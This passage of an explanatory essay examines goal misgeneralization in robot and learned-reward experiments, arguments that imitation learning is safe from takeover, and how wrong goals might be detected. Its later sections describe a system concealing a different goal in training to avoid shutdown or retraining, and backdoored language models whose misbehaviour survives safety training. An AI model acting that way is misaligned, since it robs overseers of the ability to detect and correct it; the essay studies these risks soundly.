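For example, if run $B$ scores 2 points more than run $A$, the predicted chance that $B$ is preferred is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Tien and colleagues generated the preferences from a known true reward, then used reinforcement learning to train one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

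| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward was accurate on runs like those in its training data, but policies that maximised it behaved poorly. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the patient's mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. If a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth counts as +10 and one at the mouth as 0, one 10 cm behind the mouth counts as −10 and scores better than feeding the patient. So the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and even behind it.

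Poor optimisation doesn't explain these failures, because in all three tasks the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy that did the task properly (277 against 124 in the feeding task). Larger reward networks did not reliably help. Removing irrelevant inputs generally helped, but not in the feeding task, where the problem was how the network used a relevant input. When Tien and colleagues added a penalty for straying from the situations in the training data, performance got even worse.

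This is a much clearer case of a wrong objective than the arm with the soup, because the objective is a separate function that anyone can examine. Tien and colleagues distinguish this failure from goal misgeneralization, in which the policy learns something else even though the true reward is available throughout training. Because the wrong objective is in the reward network, the result doesn't show that the policy itself represents a goal.

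A policy cloned from successful feeding runs would be unlikely to put the spoon behind someone's head, because hardly any of those runs included that movement. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, tries new behaviour and keeps whatever scores well, so it can turn a small error in the learned reward into behaviour that nobody demonstrated. Developers who add reinforcement learning to an imitation-learned policy, as Physical Intelligence did with π∗0.6, could introduce this problem if they learn the reward from similarly limited data.

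### How often wrong goals occur

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralization, so the examples provide little evidence of how likely it is in practice. One example used Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning. They gave it ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks a user for the values of unknowns and then evaluates an expression, and they chose dialogues that always had exactly two unknowns. When asked for 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. A model trained only to predict text can therefore show the effect.

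The robot experiments have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues chose changes that required new behaviour, and planted-cue experiments use a cue that the experimenter expects to mislead the policy. As a more systematic approach, Shah and colleagues suggest estimating what fraction of the features that stay fixed in training cause goal misgeneralization when testers vary them. For a kitchen robot, a tester could list every feature that never changed in the demonstrations, such as which side of the sink the rack is on, and pick some at random. The tester would then change each chosen feature and record whether the robot did the requested task, another task or nothing coherent.

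Even this would not give a rate for ordinary use, because some changes are much more common than others. If a robot does the wrong task in 60% of runs where two objects have been swapped, but objects are swapped in only 1% of runs, this fault affects 0.6% of all runs. I know of no published estimate of this kind for a robot in people's homes.

### The argument that imitation is safe

Some researchers think imitation is a poor model for the most serious alignment risks because it is one of the safer ways to train AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept everyone's death if they did. A system that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be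 a very bad imitation of a person, and an advanced system should imitate people better than that.

A commenter on Cohen and Hutter's paper agreed with the conclusion but found the argument weak. The commenter argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can't tell from history what people would do if they could. The commenter expected imitators to be safe because they won't have godlike powers, but thought that relying on an AI's weakness was a poor long-term strategy. Another reader replied that people usually gain power gradually and that most would want little more beyond a certain point, so a good imitator would behave the same way. I think the objection succeeds against the claim about seizing control but is weaker against the claim about extinction, since much of what people do shows that they want others to survive.

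Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised a different worry. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a good imitator may learn a similar planning process, though probably not exactly the same one. For example, a person might plan only so far ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters and noted that small mistakes in the imitation might be harmless.

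Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that no human action looks like one chosen by a planner that would take over the world to be sure of success. Training should therefore eliminate such a planner. This argument is convincing if the data covers a wide range of human behaviour, but less so if the right and wrong planners differ only in situations that the data leaves out, which is how robot policies learn the wrong rule.

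Cohen and Hutter also consider whether a goal-directed part could arise inside an imitator, cooperate during training to avoid modification, and pursue its own ends later. They argue that such a part would have no reason to model a world that lasts beyond the next training step. They also argue that training should gradually replace it, because its only contribution during training would be to approve the imitation, and a fixed "yes" would do that just as well. They admit that this second argument depends on the network's design.

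Robot failures are relevant to the premise that an advanced imitator imitates well. Today's policies match their demonstrators closely in familiar scenes but can still do something no demonstrator would do, such as fetching a bowl when asked for a plate. Yet the action itself, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, is one a demonstrator performed under a different instruction. Such a mistake could be dangerous if the robot were holding a knife, but it doesn't involve inventing a strategy that no human has used. The failures therefore count against perfect imitation but give little support to the fear of a takeover.

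Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, its probability also has an upper limit when the imitator acts. The proof requires an imitator that can query the demonstrator, though it does so less and less often. The result therefore doesn't cover a robot that learns only from fixed recordings.

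The reassurance may not extend to systems that start as imitators and then learn from rewards. A common safeguard is to penalise such a system for moving too far from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows that this safeguard can become unreliable when the imitator is a Bayesian model that predicts what a trusted policy would do. Cohen and Hutter also consider agents that plan over the long term a serious danger and want regulators to treat them differently from imitators.

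### Why the diagnosis matters for remedies

How to fix a failure depends on whether it comes from a wrong goal or a lack of skill. A planner like PlaNet predicts outcomes and then scores them. Better predictions should reduce its failures from lack of skill but, as Ngo and colleagues warn, can make a planner pursue a wrong goal more effectively.

Suppose someone asks an arm with such a planner for a plate. If the planner scores outcomes correctly but predicts them badly, the arm might deliver the plate in 40% of runs, and a better predictive model might raise this to 90%. If the planner scores the bowl higher than the plate, the same improvement could raise deliveries of the bowl from 40% to 90%. The arm would never deliver the plate, before or after the upgrade, so an engineer who tracked only plate deliveries would conclude that the upgrade had done nothing.

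Cloned policies have no such separate parts, but a remedy can still improve how a robot handles objects without improving which object it chooses. In the real-robot tests from *When Vision Overrides Language*, for instance, a second demonstration of each less practised task helped the arm put a cup in a basket but did not help it choose the right cup.

A lost capability can also be mistaken for a wrong goal. Demonstrations that teach an arm to tell plates from bowls won't help if plates slide out of its gripper, so it makes sense to score the choice of object and the handling separately before collecting more data.

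### Three claims that robot failures might support

A robot's failure may be evidence that its training data left the task undetermined. To show this, experimenters must find two rules that fit the demonstrations, show that the robot follows the wrong one when the rules call for different actions, and show that training on demonstrations that distinguish the rules changes its behaviour. Robot research has met this standard. After Chen and colleagues retrained their model with varied demonstrations, it mostly stopped taking the bowl to its old destination.

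This claim carries over well to other AI systems because it is about what examples can teach, not about robots. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the dangerous conditions with two numbers: the share of training situations that distinguish the goal from the proxy, and the share of situations in use that do. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when the training share is close to zero, and it matters most when the share in use is close to one.

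Developers can check the training share in advance only for proxies they have thought of. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she always met friends in restaurants. Few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the assistant's training.

A stronger claim is that learners favour certain proxies. To test it, experimenters would need to train many networks, of several designs, on data that several rules fit equally well, then count how many networks learn each rule. Xing and colleagues suggest that networks learn simple patterns first and favour features that vary widely between parts of a dataset. In robot datasets, those features tend to be visual, which would explain why policies neglect instructions. But Gerigk and colleagues found that SmolVLA and π0 failed in different ways after training on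 the same demonstrations, so the preference probably depends on the model as well as the data.

Learners can favour a proxy even when the data is not fully ambiguous. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. In its short training runs, monsters were almost always present. In longer runs, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although it had earned rewards only for apples.

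For alignment, we would need to know whether learners favour the proxies that would make a powerful system dangerous, and experiments with camera angles and bowl positions can't show this. Ngo and colleagues suggest acquiring resources as one candidate, because it helps with so many tasks that training might reinforce it as a goal. In a small example they describe from Langosco and colleagues, agents that needed keys to open boxes kept collecting keys when there were far too few boxes to use them on. An imitation experiment could train a robot on demonstrations of many chores that all begin with fetching a tool, then test whether it fetches the tool for a chore that doesn't need it.

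The most worrying claim is that AI systems acquire goals they would act to protect. A robot that goes back for a bowl after someone takes it away is protecting a result. To protect its goal, it would have to act to prevent people from changing what it pursues, for example by fetching the plate whenever it expected that fetching the bowl would lead engineers to retrain it. Evidence for this would have to show that the system represents an outcome and plans towards it, that it has information about its own training, and that it behaves differently when it expects correction.

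The robot studies provide no such evidence. None of the studies that looked inside the networks tested for planning towards a proxy. Policies that receive only camera images, joint positions and an instruction also have little information about whether anyone will retrain them. π0.5 encodes the name of the requested object while reaching for another, but there is no evidence that it represents its own action as unintended. A robot can meet the behavioural definitions of goal misgeneralization without supporting this claim.

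A system with the wrong goal may also show no failures in training. Shah and colleagues compare a system that does what its designers intended with one that has another goal but knows that bad behaviour would get it shut down. The two behave identically in training. Ngo and colleagues add that good behaviour would help the second system keep its goal, since training changes a system less when it is already earning high rewards.

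In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and others trained language models to misbehave when the date in the prompt indicated that training was over. In the largest models, the behaviour often survived safety training. The experiment shows that planted behaviour can persist, but not whether ordinary training would produce such behaviour.
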